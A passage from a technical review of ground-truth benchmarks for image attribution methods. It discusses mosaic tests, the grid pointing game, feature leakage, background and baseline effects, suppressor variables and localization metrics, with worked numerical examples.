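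A failure on a simple image can be strong evidence of how a method will behave on photographs if the cause of the failure is known. The version of LRP that uses only positive contributions got the signs of the circles and squares wrong because of its formula, which is the same for every image. A low rank with no known cause is weaker evidence. For example, someone who picked a method for photographs by its *FunnyBirds* score would have rejected DeepLIFT, the best of the four older methods on ImageNet.

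Success on a simple image is weaker evidence, because a method can succeed there for the wrong reason. If the only object is a white letter on black, an edge detector will put all its attribution on the letter without using the network. On a photograph with a planted patch, the same detector also marks the outlines of everything else. A trial on the user's own photographs is a harder test, but the planted clue has to resemble the one the user is worried about. For example, SHAP's good results with watermarks are weak evidence that it will find a blurred edge.

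## Position of the visual elements

A map that always highlights the middle of the picture doesn't use the network, just as an edge detector doesn't, but it can look convincing because photographers tend to centre their subject. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, warn that people typically design attribution methods to pick out prominent, central or high-contrast areas. Where a benchmark's designers put the visual elements determines whether it can expose a preference for the centre.

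Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list ten benchmarks with random positions, where an element can appear anywhere in the image, and six with predefined positions, where the designers fix the possible locations. With random positions, neither the network nor the attribution map can rely on location to get the right answer, but elements can overlap, as the objects in CLEVR-XAI often do. Predefined positions keep the elements apart and usually make all targets the same size, so blurring lowers a map's score equally on all targets.

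### Maps that always mark the centre

Suppose an image measures 100 × 100 pixels and a square of 20 × 20 pixels determines its class. The score is the share of attribution inside this square. The table gives the average score of three maps.

| Map | Square always in the centre | Square at a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the square, wherever it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always marks the central 20 × 20 pixels | 1.00 | 0.06 |
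| Gives every pixel the same value | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the square is always in the centre of the image, the benchmark can't distinguish a correct map from a fixed map that highlights the centre. When the square is placed at random, the fixed map scores lower than the correct one but still slightly higher than a uniform map, because any element that has to fit inside the image covers the middle more often than the edges. For example, a 20-by-20-pixel square can take 6,561 positions in a 100-by-100-pixel image. It covers a pixel in the middle in 400 of them, but a corner pixel in only one. Experimenters can measure the fixed map's advantage by scoring it alongside the maps from the attribution methods.

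### Mosaics and the Focus score

Mosaics make it possible to test for such biases with ordinary photographs and an existing network. Arias-Duart and colleagues calculate their Focus score in five steps:

1. Choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Take two images of that class and two of other classes, none of them from the training set.
3. Arrange the four images at random in a 2 × 2 grid. Each measures 224 × 224 pixels, the size of the network's training images, so the mosaic measures 448 × 448.
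4. Compute the attribution map for the target class and set all negative values to zero.
5. Divide the attribution on the two target images by the total.

As a formula, with $R_c$ for the sum of positive attribution for class $c$ in a region, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the target images and $m$ for the whole mosaic:

$$F(m) = \frac{R_c(x_1) + R_c(x_2)}{R_c(m)}$$

If the two cat images, which are the targets, receive 40 and 30 units of attribution and the two dog images receive 20 and 10, the score is 0.7 because 70 of the 100 units fall on the targets. The target images fill half the mosaic, so randomly spread attribution scores 0.5 on average. A blob of attribution in the exact middle also scores 0.5, because a quarter of it falls on each image. An edge detector should score about 0.5 too, since all four images contain outlines.

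Arias-Duart and colleagues chose this design because it leaves the pixels of each photograph unchanged, so only the borders between the photographs are out of distribution. However, the network has to process an image that is four times as large as usual and shows several subjects at once.

The first experiment tested whether the arrangement of the images matters. It compared the six ways to place two target images in the four cells, plus random placement. Each configuration had 2,812 mosaics of cats and dogs, with "cat" as the target, and the experiment used Grad-CAM maps for VGG16, a standard convolutional network. Focus tended to be higher when the two cat pictures shared a side, especially when both were in the top row. It was also higher for the right-hand column than for the left, but by a smaller margin.

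Blurred maps could explain why adjacent cats score higher. All four inner borders of the mosaic separate a cat from a dog when the cats are diagonal to each other, but only two do when the cats are side by side, so attribution can spill onto the dogs across fewer borders. Spilling alone doesn't explain the difference between the top and bottom rows, because the number of borders is the same for both. That difference may arise because a cat's face is often in the upper part of a photograph. In the bottom row, the faces would then be close to the dogs above them, and more of their attribution would spill onto the dogs. Turning the photographs upside down would test this, although the network may recognise upside-down cats less well.

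Arias-Duart and colleagues could not be sure that the same pattern would hold for other classes, so they used random arrangements from then on. This stops a preference for the top row from raising the average, though it doesn't remove the preference. A map that always marks the top row scores 1 when both cats are in that row, 0 when both are in the bottom row, and 0.5 in the other four arrangements.

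Grad-CAM's average Focus was 0.94 on the trained network and 0.49 on a copy with random weights. In three architectures, randomising only the last layer lowered the score to about 0.5. A high Focus score therefore depends on what the network has learned and can't come from the look of the pictures alone. But the check covers only which photographs a map marks, so a map that always marked the cat's tail would score 1 even if the network used only the face.

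### Six methods compared

The main comparison covers three networks and four collections of images, for twelve combinations. These are three of the twelve, with average Focus scores from 2021. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the grids differently.

| Method | Dogs and cats, VGG16 | Indoor scenes, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | not tested | not tested |
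| LRP | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM had the highest score in eight of the twelve combinations, LRP in three and LIME in one. LRP's score varied more with the network. On the indoor scenes, it was 0.60 with VGG16 and 0.92 with ResNet-18. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that LRP works best on accurate models. These two networks had accuracies of 69% and 76%, so accuracy may only partly explain the difference in LRP's scores.

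They call Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad nearly random, which fits the results for dogs and cats but is too strong for ImageNet. The score of 0.61 is an average over 10,000 mosaics, and individual scores typically differed from it by about 0.09, so chance can't explain its distance from 0.5. Integrated Gradients seems to respond to the class, but only weakly.

### Evidence in the wrong photograph

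Focus assumes that evidence for a class lies mostly in images of that class. Suppose the target is "dog" and one of the cat pictures contains a shaggy brown rug that looks like a dog. The network might get 40 units of evidence from each of the two dogs and 20 from the rug. A faithful map marks all three and scores 80/100, or 0.8. A map that leaves out the rug scores 1, although it hides a mistake in the network's reasoning.

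Arias-Duart and colleagues found that part of the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" fell on the head of a common iguana in one mosaic, apparently because the large round scale on the iguana's jaw resembles the eye-like spots on peacock feathers. Focus was 0.49 in that mosaic, where the scale was visible, and 0.82 in another where it was hardly visible.

They use such low scores to look for biases in the network. Their procedure finds the pairs of classes with the lowest average Focus, and a person then inspects the best and worst mosaics for each pair. It also turned up classroom images in which the network seemed to find little evidence because they showed no tables. This is a sensible way to find possible biases, but it treats a low Focus as a fault of the network, whereas ranking attribution methods by Focus treats it as a fault of the method. Covering the iguana's scale and checking whether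 the peacock score falls would show which interpretation is right.

### The grid pointing game

*Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) uses a stricter mosaic. Its grid pointing game arranges nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid. For each class, the score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of that class, and the chance level is 1/9, or about 0.11.

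This design controls for fixed maps, which are the same for all nine classes, without shuffling. A fixed map divides its attribution among the nine cells, and these shares add up to 1, so its average over the nine classes is 1/9 in every grid, whether it marks the centre, the top row or every edge. Focus uses only one target class per mosaic, so it depends on random arrangement to control for fixed maps.

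The network must be able to classify the images used in the grid. If it doesn't recognise a photograph shown alone, a faithful map won't necessarily highlight that photograph in the grid, and the score will be close to random. Böhle and colleagues therefore chose the images to which the network gave the highest scores for the correct class, 500 from one collection and 250 from another. Their results describe how methods perform on easy photographs, which may not be the ones that need explaining.

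Even when a network classifies each photograph confidently, features in one cell of the grid can affect the score for a class shown in another. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives an example with two breeds of dog. The network recognises each breed from its own photograph, but when both are in the grid, features of one dog affect the score for the other breed. Convolutional networks collect evidence at every position and pool it into a single score per class, so every photograph in the grid can affect every score. A map that marks both dogs may therefore be faithful, although the grid pointing game counts half of it as an error.

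### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues solve this problem by changing the network. In their test, called DiFull because it fully disconnects the cells, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores. The score for the top-left photograph depends on that photograph alone, so attributing any of it to another photograph is certainly wrong.

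One evaluation uses 2 × 2 grids with images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. The attribution map is for the top-left classification head. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will also mark the bottom-right corner, which has no influence on that head's score.

Grad-CAM failed in this way in 2022 because it averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose a two-by-two grid of values in the last convolutional layer responds to dogs' ears, with 8 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two. Only the top-left cell affects the score, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM multiplies every value by the average gradient, 0.25. The top-left and bottom-right cells therefore both receive 2, and the top-left cell gets half of the attribution when it should get all of it. Layer-CAM, a related method, avoids the error by multiplying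 each value by the gradient at its own position, which gives 8 to the top-left cell and 0 to the rest.

This result doesn't show that Grad-CAM makes the same error on ordinary networks. A ResNet pools over all positions directly after its last convolutional layer, so the gradient there is normally the same at every position, and averaging it loses no information. The error appears when only some positions affect the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) suggests that it could matter for networks that learn to rely on one fixed region of the image.

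Most of the gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but this is weak evidence in their favour because the disconnected pixels have a gradient of exactly zero, so these methods can't mark them. Noise scattered over the top-left photograph would also score perfectly. Rao and colleagues accept that DiFull can't be used to evaluate attribution within the correct cell, and describe it as a coarse check that any faithful method should pass.

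LRP also passed, but it can give very different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues proved this with a contrived example. They added a layer with two extra units that collect the values from the disconnected cells, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The two cancel out, so the network's scores stay the same. The version of LRP they tested follows only positive contributions through such a layer, so it sent nearly all the attribution through the positive unit to photographs that had no influence on the scores.

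### Comparing methods at the same depth

The comparisons with Grad-CAM have another weakness. People usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the final part of the network. Integrated Gradients usually goes back to the pixels, which is harder. Rao and colleagues therefore propose ML-Att, which compares the methods by computing each one at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. To compute Integrated Gradients at a later layer, for example, they treat that layer's values as if they were the input image.

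These are the results on the grid pointing game in the 2023 version, which used VGG19 and ResNet-152:

| Method | At the pixels | At the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | poor | good, similar to Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | poor | good |
| LRP | good | good |
| RISE | poor | poor |

Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients disappears when both are applied at the same network depth. Rao and colleagues found similar trends in five other convolutional networks. In the Focus results, Grad-CAM scored 0.88 on ImageNet and Integrated Gradients 0.61, but much of that difference probably comes from the layer at which each method is applied.

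Someone choosing a method still has to decide which layer to use. Maps from the last layer are coarse and leave most of the network unexplained. Interpreting them also requires assuming that each position in that layer represents the corresponding part of the image, although it may have received information from a much wider area. Maps at the pixel level cover the whole network but are noisy.

Blurring the noisy maps recovers some of the missing information. Rao and colleagues averaged Integrated Gradients over neighbouring pixels, including the negative values. With a window of 257 × 257 pixels on VGG19, the blurred maps located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also made the two methods succeed and fail on the same images more often. With a window of 129 × 129 pixels, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but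 only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. This suggests that the original maps contained information about which photograph mattered, hidden among positive and negative values that largely cancel. But the larger window is wider than a single photograph, so maps blurred with it show little about which part of the photograph the network used.

LRP scored well with rules that give extra weight to positive contributions, but badly at the pixels when it treated positive and negative contributions almost equally. Rao and colleagues think the successful rules preserve the signs that contributions have near the end of the network, where locating the right photograph is easier. If so, LRP's accurate localization at the pixels partly reflects the last layers, and its map may leave out negative contributions from earlier layers.

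The fixed cells also let researchers average the maps of many grids, because the correct region is always in the same place. Rao and colleagues sorted the maps for the top-left cell from best to worst and averaged them in groups, which showed each method's typical failures without relying on a few chosen examples. But in the Focus experiment, the position of the target photographs affected the score, so results for the top-left cell may not hold exactly for the others.

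### When placement changes the network

Moving photographs around a mosaic doesn't change the network, which is already trained. In benchmarks that train a new network, the placement of the elements also affects what the network learns. One example is BlockMNIST, in which Shah and colleagues stack a digit and a meaningless patch in random order.

The gradients of ordinary networks trained on these images marked the patch as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues then made a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper half. The gradients of networks trained on this version marked the digit and almost nothing in the patch. The result was the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

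They call the effect feature leakage: the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. A simplified version with two pixels per half shows how it can arise. A "1" lights up the first pixel of its half and a "0" lights up the second, while the patch lights up both at half strength. The score is a weighted sum, and a positive score means "1". This image has a "1" on top:

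| | Top, first | Top, second | Bottom, first | Bottom, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight if the digit can be in either half | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Weight × brightness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight if the digit is always on top | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When the digit can be in either half, the network needs to recognise it in both, so the weights are equally large at the top and bottom. The gradient equals the weights, so it marks the patch as strongly as the digit. The gradient correctly indicates that drawing a digit in the lower half would change the score, but it is misleading as an explanation of this image's score, because blanking the whole patch does not change it.

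Better methods may leak too, possibly for the reason shown in the third row, where the patch's two pixels contribute 0.5 and −0.5 and cancel out. A map with these values is correct for each pixel, but a benchmark that expects no attribution on the patch counts them as errors. Shah and colleagues found leakage in Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and Occlusion. Blanking the entire patch changed almost no predictions, but individual pixels could still have affected the score, so some of this leakage may be faithful.

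Shah and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier that separates the classes by the largest possible margin and has equally large gradients in every place where the evidence could appear, with none where it never does. They proved only that such a classifier exists, but in an experiment on images with ten inputs, where the evidence could be in any of the first five, a trained network also had equal gradients on all five.

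Training can also prevent the leakage, even when the digit's position is random. When Shah and colleagues trained networks to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels, the gradients marked only the digit, though it could be in either half of the image.

The networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top had learned to rely on the upper half of the image. They classified all test images correctly with the digit on top, but only about 55% with the digit at the bottom, where guessing would give 50%. BlockMNIST-Top is therefore a poor test of attribution methods by itself, because a map that always marks the upper half would also be perfect. Comparing the two versions is more informative. The gradient was computed the same way in both, so the differences between the maps must come from what the networks learned.

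### Whether "predefined" is the right category

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues classify the position of the visual elements in BlockMNIST as predefined, although they describe the digit as equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The photographs in a Focus mosaic also change places at random. Guidotti's pattern also lies in a grid of cells, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues classify its position as random.

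The label combines two separate properties: whether elements are restricted to certain cells and whether their positions vary from image to image. Three categories would describe the designs better.

| Placement | Examples | Average score of a map that never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ross and colleagues, BlockMNIST-Top | can be perfect |
| Shuffled among fixed cells | Focus, the grid pointing game, BlockMNIST | chance |
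| Anywhere in the image | Kim and colleagues, Mamalakis and colleagues | close to chance, with some advantage for the centre |

Guidotti's grid would move to the middle row, with the mosaics, if the pattern is equally likely to be in any cell. The benchmark of Zhou and colleagues would move to the top row, because the correct region is fixed for each network. A map that always marked this region would score 100% without using the network.

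## Choice of background

Moving the elements around can detect a method whose map never changes, but not one that marks whatever is visible, as an edge detector does. A benchmark can detect the second kind only if the image contains visible content besides the elements.

On a uniform background, an attribution map can extend past the edge of the relevant element or highlight a second, irrelevant element, but there is no irrelevant texture to highlight. A compositional background, such as the scenes onto which Yang and Kim pasted their objects, has plenty of irrelevant detail. A mosaic has no background, so its score reflects attribution to the wrong photograph but not mistakes within the right one.

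### A baseline in the colour of the background

Integrated Gradients computes a pixel's attribution by multiplying its average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between its brightness in the image and in the baseline. If the two are equal, the attribution is zero, whatever the gradient. With a black baseline, the method therefore can't produce false positives on a black background or highlight black parts of the element.

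Suppose a classifier's score for a class is $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$. The first two pixels belong to a shape that is partly white and partly black, and the third is black background. The background was black in every training image, so the third pixel's weight never affected the score and stayed at its random starting value of 1.

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Attribution, black baseline | Attribution, white baseline |
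|---|---|---|---|---|
| White part of the shape | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black part of the shape | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Black background | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both baselines have a score of 0, so both maps add up to the image's score of 2. The share of absolute attribution inside the shape is 100% with the black baseline and 75% with the white one. Yet the map with the black baseline leaves out the pixel to which the network is most sensitive. The −1 in the last column is also correct as a comparison with a white image, since turning the background pixel white would raise the score by 1. The benchmark counts it as an error because the mask is zero at that pixel.

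Input × Gradient has the same advantage on black backgrounds, and so does Occlusion with a black patch, because covering black with black changes nothing. The plain gradient lacks this advantage and would give the background pixel a score of 1. Kim and colleagues drew white shapes on black, which may have affected their results. The methods that failed even under their simple rules, such as Gradient and Guided Backprop, do not multiply by the pixel's brightness.

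A baseline that matches the background can also raise scores when the background isn't black. On the grey scenes of CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients scored much better with an average-colour baseline than with a black one. Most of each scene is grey surface, so the average colour is close to the background, which probably explains part of the improvement. Repeating a test with a second baseline or a recoloured background would show how much a method's score depends on this match.

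### Cells on three backgrounds

Tjoa and Guan varied the background within one dataset. They drew nine types of cell on three kinds of background, one of them dark, and added a tenth class of images with no cell. They applied eight attribution methods to three kinds of network, which classified 95% to 99% of the test images correctly.

Earlier research had found that DeepLIFT tends to return a large part of the input image. In this experiment from the early 2020s, it filtered out much of the background noise. Tjoa and Guan suggest that its behaviour depends on the dataset. A black baseline would be enough to produce this filtering on the dark background.

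Many of the methods marked only the borders of the cells. On images without a cell, the maps generally showed a lattice of dots. Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backprop, produced a similar grid on images that did contain cells, so the dots more likely come from the methods' calculations than from anything in the picture. Images that contain only background make such artefacts easy to find.

Tjoa and Guan mention the backgrounds as a possible reason why maps for the same class of cell varied in quality. But their average scores combine all the test images, so they don't show whether one background caused more errors than another.

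### Pixels that cancel noise

The background can also contain suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of a part of the background that shows how bright the lighting is, which a network can use to correct the object's brightness.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, reduce the idea to two inputs:

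$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The signal $s$ determines the class, and $d$ is noise, such as the lighting. The best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$, because the noise cancels and leaves exactly $s$. Suppose $s$ is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the noise is either 2 or 5:

| Class | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
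| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The second pixel takes the same two values in both classes, so by itself it gives no information about the class. The model still has to use it, because no cut-off on the first pixel separates the classes, since 3 belongs to A and 4 to B. The difference between the two pixels always identifies the class correctly.

The gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so the two are equal in size. Blanking the second pixel in the third image raises the score from −1 to 1 and changes the answer from B to A.

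### Tetrominoes in noise

Benchmarks with pasted objects mostly exclude suppressors. A dog pasted into a bedroom replaces the pixels it covers and doesn't share the room's lighting, so the bedroom can't help to correct the dog's brightness. XAI-TRIS, which is not among the sixteen benchmarks in the February 2026 review, blends the element with the background instead:

$$x = \alpha\,a + (1-\alpha)\,b$$

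Here $a$ is the shape, $b$ is the background, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the shape stands out. The shapes are tetrominoes, figures made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** class 0 has a T near the top left, and class 1 has an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and places are the same, but the image is $(1-\alpha a)\,b$. The noise averages zero, so the shape changes how widely a pixel's value varies and not its average.
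- **Moved and rotated:** the class still depends on the shape, which can be anywhere and can point in any of four directions.
- **XOR:** both shapes are in every image, and each is either added to the background or subtracted from it. Class 0 treats both shapes the same way, and class 1 treats them in opposite ways.

The correct answer is a mask of the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask covers both possible shape positions, because an empty top-left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right.

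Each task comes with three backgrounds. In white noise, every pixel is random and independent of the others. In smoothed noise, the values change gradually across the image. The third background uses ImageNet photographs converted to greyscale.

Smoothing creates suppressors because it gives a pixel just outside the shape almost the same noise as one just inside, so a network can subtract the outer pixel from the inner one to cancel most of the noise. The scheme of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues would not capture this difference, because it would label all three backgrounds compositional.

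Clark and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ for each combination until the networks averaged at least 80% accuracy. The table gives the chosen $\alpha$ and the accuracy of the convolutional network.

| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03, 90.1% | 0.02, 99.9% | 0.1, 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64, 100% | 0.04, 98.5% | 0.3, 91.3% |
| Moved and rotated | 0.575, 100% | 0.375, 100% | 0.6, 99.9% |
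| XOR | 0.1, 100% | 0.1, 100% | 0.2, 100% |

On the linear task, the network was more accurate in smoothed noise even though the shape was fainter. This suggests that the network used the surroundings to cancel the noise.

### How methods and edge filters scored

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and, for the linear task only, a linear model. They also scored four maps that don't depend on the network: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random values, and the image itself. The main scores were the share of absolute attribution inside the mask and a score based on the earth mover's distance. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zero, but the background pixels vary around zero, so the method could wrongly mark them as important.

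No method was best in every case in 2023. On the linear task, most methods scored about the same for all three kinds of model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed partly to handle suppressors, did well on this task. They were also the best methods on XOR, where they benefit from learning both shapes, but they did worse on moved shapes.

Most methods did better on the multiplicative task than on moved shapes. The fully connected network's maps were relatively better when the shapes had fixed places, and the convolutional network's maps were better when the shapes moved. On photographs, the fully connected network's maps tended to mark irrelevant detail, while the convolutional network's maps remained good. LIME produced no meaningful maps at this image size, though it did better on a version with 8 × 8 pixels.

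Smoothed noise lowered the scores in most cases, most clearly for the share of attribution on moved shapes. On moved shapes and XOR with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method. The filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, so the shape's outline stands out against smoothed noise, which has almost no sharp changes, but less so against white noise, where nearly every pixel differs from the next. Clark and colleagues add that the moved shapes were unusually conspicuous because the networks needed a high $\alpha$ to learn that task.

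They attribute the lower scores in smoothed noise to suppressors. For moved shapes, however, $\alpha$ also falls from 0.575 to 0.375, which makes the shape fainter. Gjølbye and colleagues removed this difference by keeping $\alpha$ at 0.2 while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise in XOR images of 8 × 8 pixels. All the existing methods got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew, which is good evidence that correlated noise lowers the scores by itself.

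### Removing suppressors from a map

The one method that stayed stable in that experiment was PatternLocal, which Gjølbye and colleagues introduced. It begins with a linear model fitted around the image, like the one LIME uses. It applies this linear model to the training images, counting those near the original image more heavily, and gives each feature the value

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

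Here $\tilde y$ is the linear model's output, and $\lambda$ stabilizes the estimate when there are few similar images. The covariance measures how much the feature and the output rise and fall together. In the two-pixel example, the output is $s$. The suppressor $x_2 = d$ varies independently of $s$, so its attribution is 0, while the attribution of $x_1$ is 1 when $\lambda = 0$.

For the fully connected network, PatternLocal did much better than the other methods on XOR and on moved shapes in white noise. On moved shapes in smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but matched or did worse than the edge filters. The comparison somewhat favours PatternLocal because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several methods had none. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned these settings on a separate set of images to bring each method's maps close to the correct answer, which users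 don't have for ordinary images.

The second test used slices from 1,007 brain scans of healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each slice. A convolutional network distinguished compact lesions from irregular ones with over 90% accuracy. The table shows the 2025 results for entire maps and for only the parts with an attribution above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. Lower values are better in every column.

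| Method | Distance, entire map | Share outside lesions, entire map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

The results on brain scans don't support Gjølbye and colleagues' conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. On entire maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME. With the cut-off at 0.9, it had the smallest distance, but all five gradient-based methods in the full comparison put a smaller share of attribution outside the lesions. Their shares varied widely between images, while PatternLocal's were much steadier. On these scans, PatternLocal worked with superpixels that include healthy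 tissue around a lesion, so it could hardly have reached a low share.

The baseline may have helped the competing methods Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP), which had the three lowest shares of attribution outside the lesions on entire maps. All three multiply by the input's difference from a baseline, so if the baseline was black, they couldn't mark the black area around the brain.

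PatternLocal also needs training images in which a given position shows the same thing in every image. Brain scans are aligned in this way, but ordinary photographs usually aren't.

### Two definitions of a correct map

Clark and colleagues count attribution on a suppressor as an error. They accept a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, or if the designers built such an association into the data. They are concerned about what people conclude from a map. For example, Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. If the map marks both regions, a doctor may believe the unaffected region is involved in the disease.

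In their September 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose ground truth about the model over ground truth about the data, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. Kim and colleagues likewise hold that a correct evaluation depends on the model's reasoning. By this standard, the map should include the noise probe. If the probe came loose, the prediction could change, and an engineer looking for the fault would need to know that the model uses the probe.

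To compare the two definitions on a single model, suppose a third pixel, $x_3 = s$, contains the signal without noise, but the model happened to learn $x_1 - x_2$ and does not use $x_3$.

| Pixel | Associated with the label | Changes the model's output | Weight in the model | PatternLocal's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = s + d$ | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = d$ | no | yes | −1 | 0 |
| $x_3 = s$ | yes | no | 0 | 1 |

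The weights follow the third column and PatternLocal's values follow the second. PatternLocal leaves out the suppressor, but it marks a pixel that the model never uses. Gjølbye and colleagues use the model's output in their formula instead of the true label to explain the model rather than the task. This doesn't prevent the error, because an unused pixel can still vary with the output.

The definition based on labels has its own problem, which appears in XOR. In both classes, each shape is added as often as it is subtracted, so a pixel of the T has no association with the label by itself. It is informative only in combination with the L, just as $x_2$ is informative only in combination with $x_1$. A test of single pixels would therefore reject the shapes along with the suppressors. Clark and colleagues can still call the shapes important because they built the images and know that the shapes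 determine the label, but nobody has such knowledge about an ordinary photograph.

More experiments of the same kind can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same result. If a network uses the surroundings to cancel noise, a method faithful to the network should mark the surroundings, and its score against a mask of the shape should fall. Clark and colleagues see the fall as a failure of the methods, while by the other definition it may be a sign that they work. Someone looking for signs of a disease needs Clark and colleagues' reading, but the other is better for someone who wants a faithful map.

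On a white-noise background, the definitions mostly agree, because the pixels around the shape contain no information about the noise under it. A network that has learned the task well should ignore these pixels, so attribution to them is probably an error under either definition.

For smoothed noise, an experimenter could replace the surroundings with a new sample of noise and record how the output changes. But a suppressor is useful only because it matches the noise under the shape, so replacing it alone always produces an image unlike those in training. The change in output would then reflect both the network's normal use of the background and its response to an unfamiliar image.

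## Measures that compare a map with the correct answer

Even when researchers agree on the correct answer, they must choose a formula for comparing a map with it, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same maps in opposite orders. The February 2026 review sorts these formulas into four kinds: spatial alignment, statistical agreement, distribution-based and comparative. A picture of ten pixels in a row can show how the formulas differ. The element that determines the class fills pixels 1 to 4, and there are two maps to compare, each with values that add up to 1.

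| | Pixel 1 | Pixels 2 to 4, each | Pixels 5 to 7, each | Pixels 8 to 10, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Map A concentrates on one pixel of the element and wrongly marks three pixels outside it. Map B highlights the whole element, but only slightly more strongly than the background.

### Spatial alignment

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest attribution. A map is a hit if that pixel lies in the element, and the score is the share of images whose maps are hits. Both maps are hits. The other nine pixels don't affect the result, so a map could mark the whole background almost as strongly as the element and still be a hit.

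Intersection over union first requires a decision about which pixels count as marked. With $M$ for the marked pixels, $G$ for the pixels of the element and $|\cdot|$ for the number of pixels in a set:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}, \qquad \mathrm{precision} = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|M|}, \qquad \mathrm{recall} = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|G|}$$

If a pixel counts as marked when its attribution is at least half the map's highest, map A marks only pixel 1, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an IoU of 0.25. Map B marks all ten pixels, so its precision is 0.4, its recall is 1 and its IoU is 0.4. If a pixel instead counts as marked when its attribution is above 0.10, map B marks exactly the element's pixels and its IoU rises to 1. None of the three measures depends on how far a pixel is above or below the cut-off.

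*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022), which applies attribution methods to heart recordings, avoids the cut-off by marking as many points as the abnormal heartbeats contain. Rank accuracy, which Arras and colleagues introduced with CLEVR-XAI, uses the same idea. With $T_K$ for the $K$ pixels with the highest attribution, and $K$ equal to the size of the element:

$$\mathrm{rank\ accuracy} = \frac{|T_K\cap G|}{|G|}$$

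The top four pixels of map A are 1, 5, 6 and 7, so it scores 0.25. Only the order of the pixels counts, so map B scores a perfect 1 even though 48% of its attribution lies outside the element.

When the marked set is as large as the element, precision and recall both equal the rank accuracy $r$, and the IoU is $r/(2-r)$, so all four measures rank maps of a single image in the same order. Over several images, average IoU can still rank methods differently from average $r$. A method with $r = 0.5$ on every image has an average IoU of 0.33, while a method with $r = 1$ on half the images and 0 on the rest has the same average $r$ but an average IoU of 0.5.

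Mass accuracy, the other measure from CLEVR-XAI, is the share of attribution inside the element. With $e_i$ for the attribution of pixel $i$:

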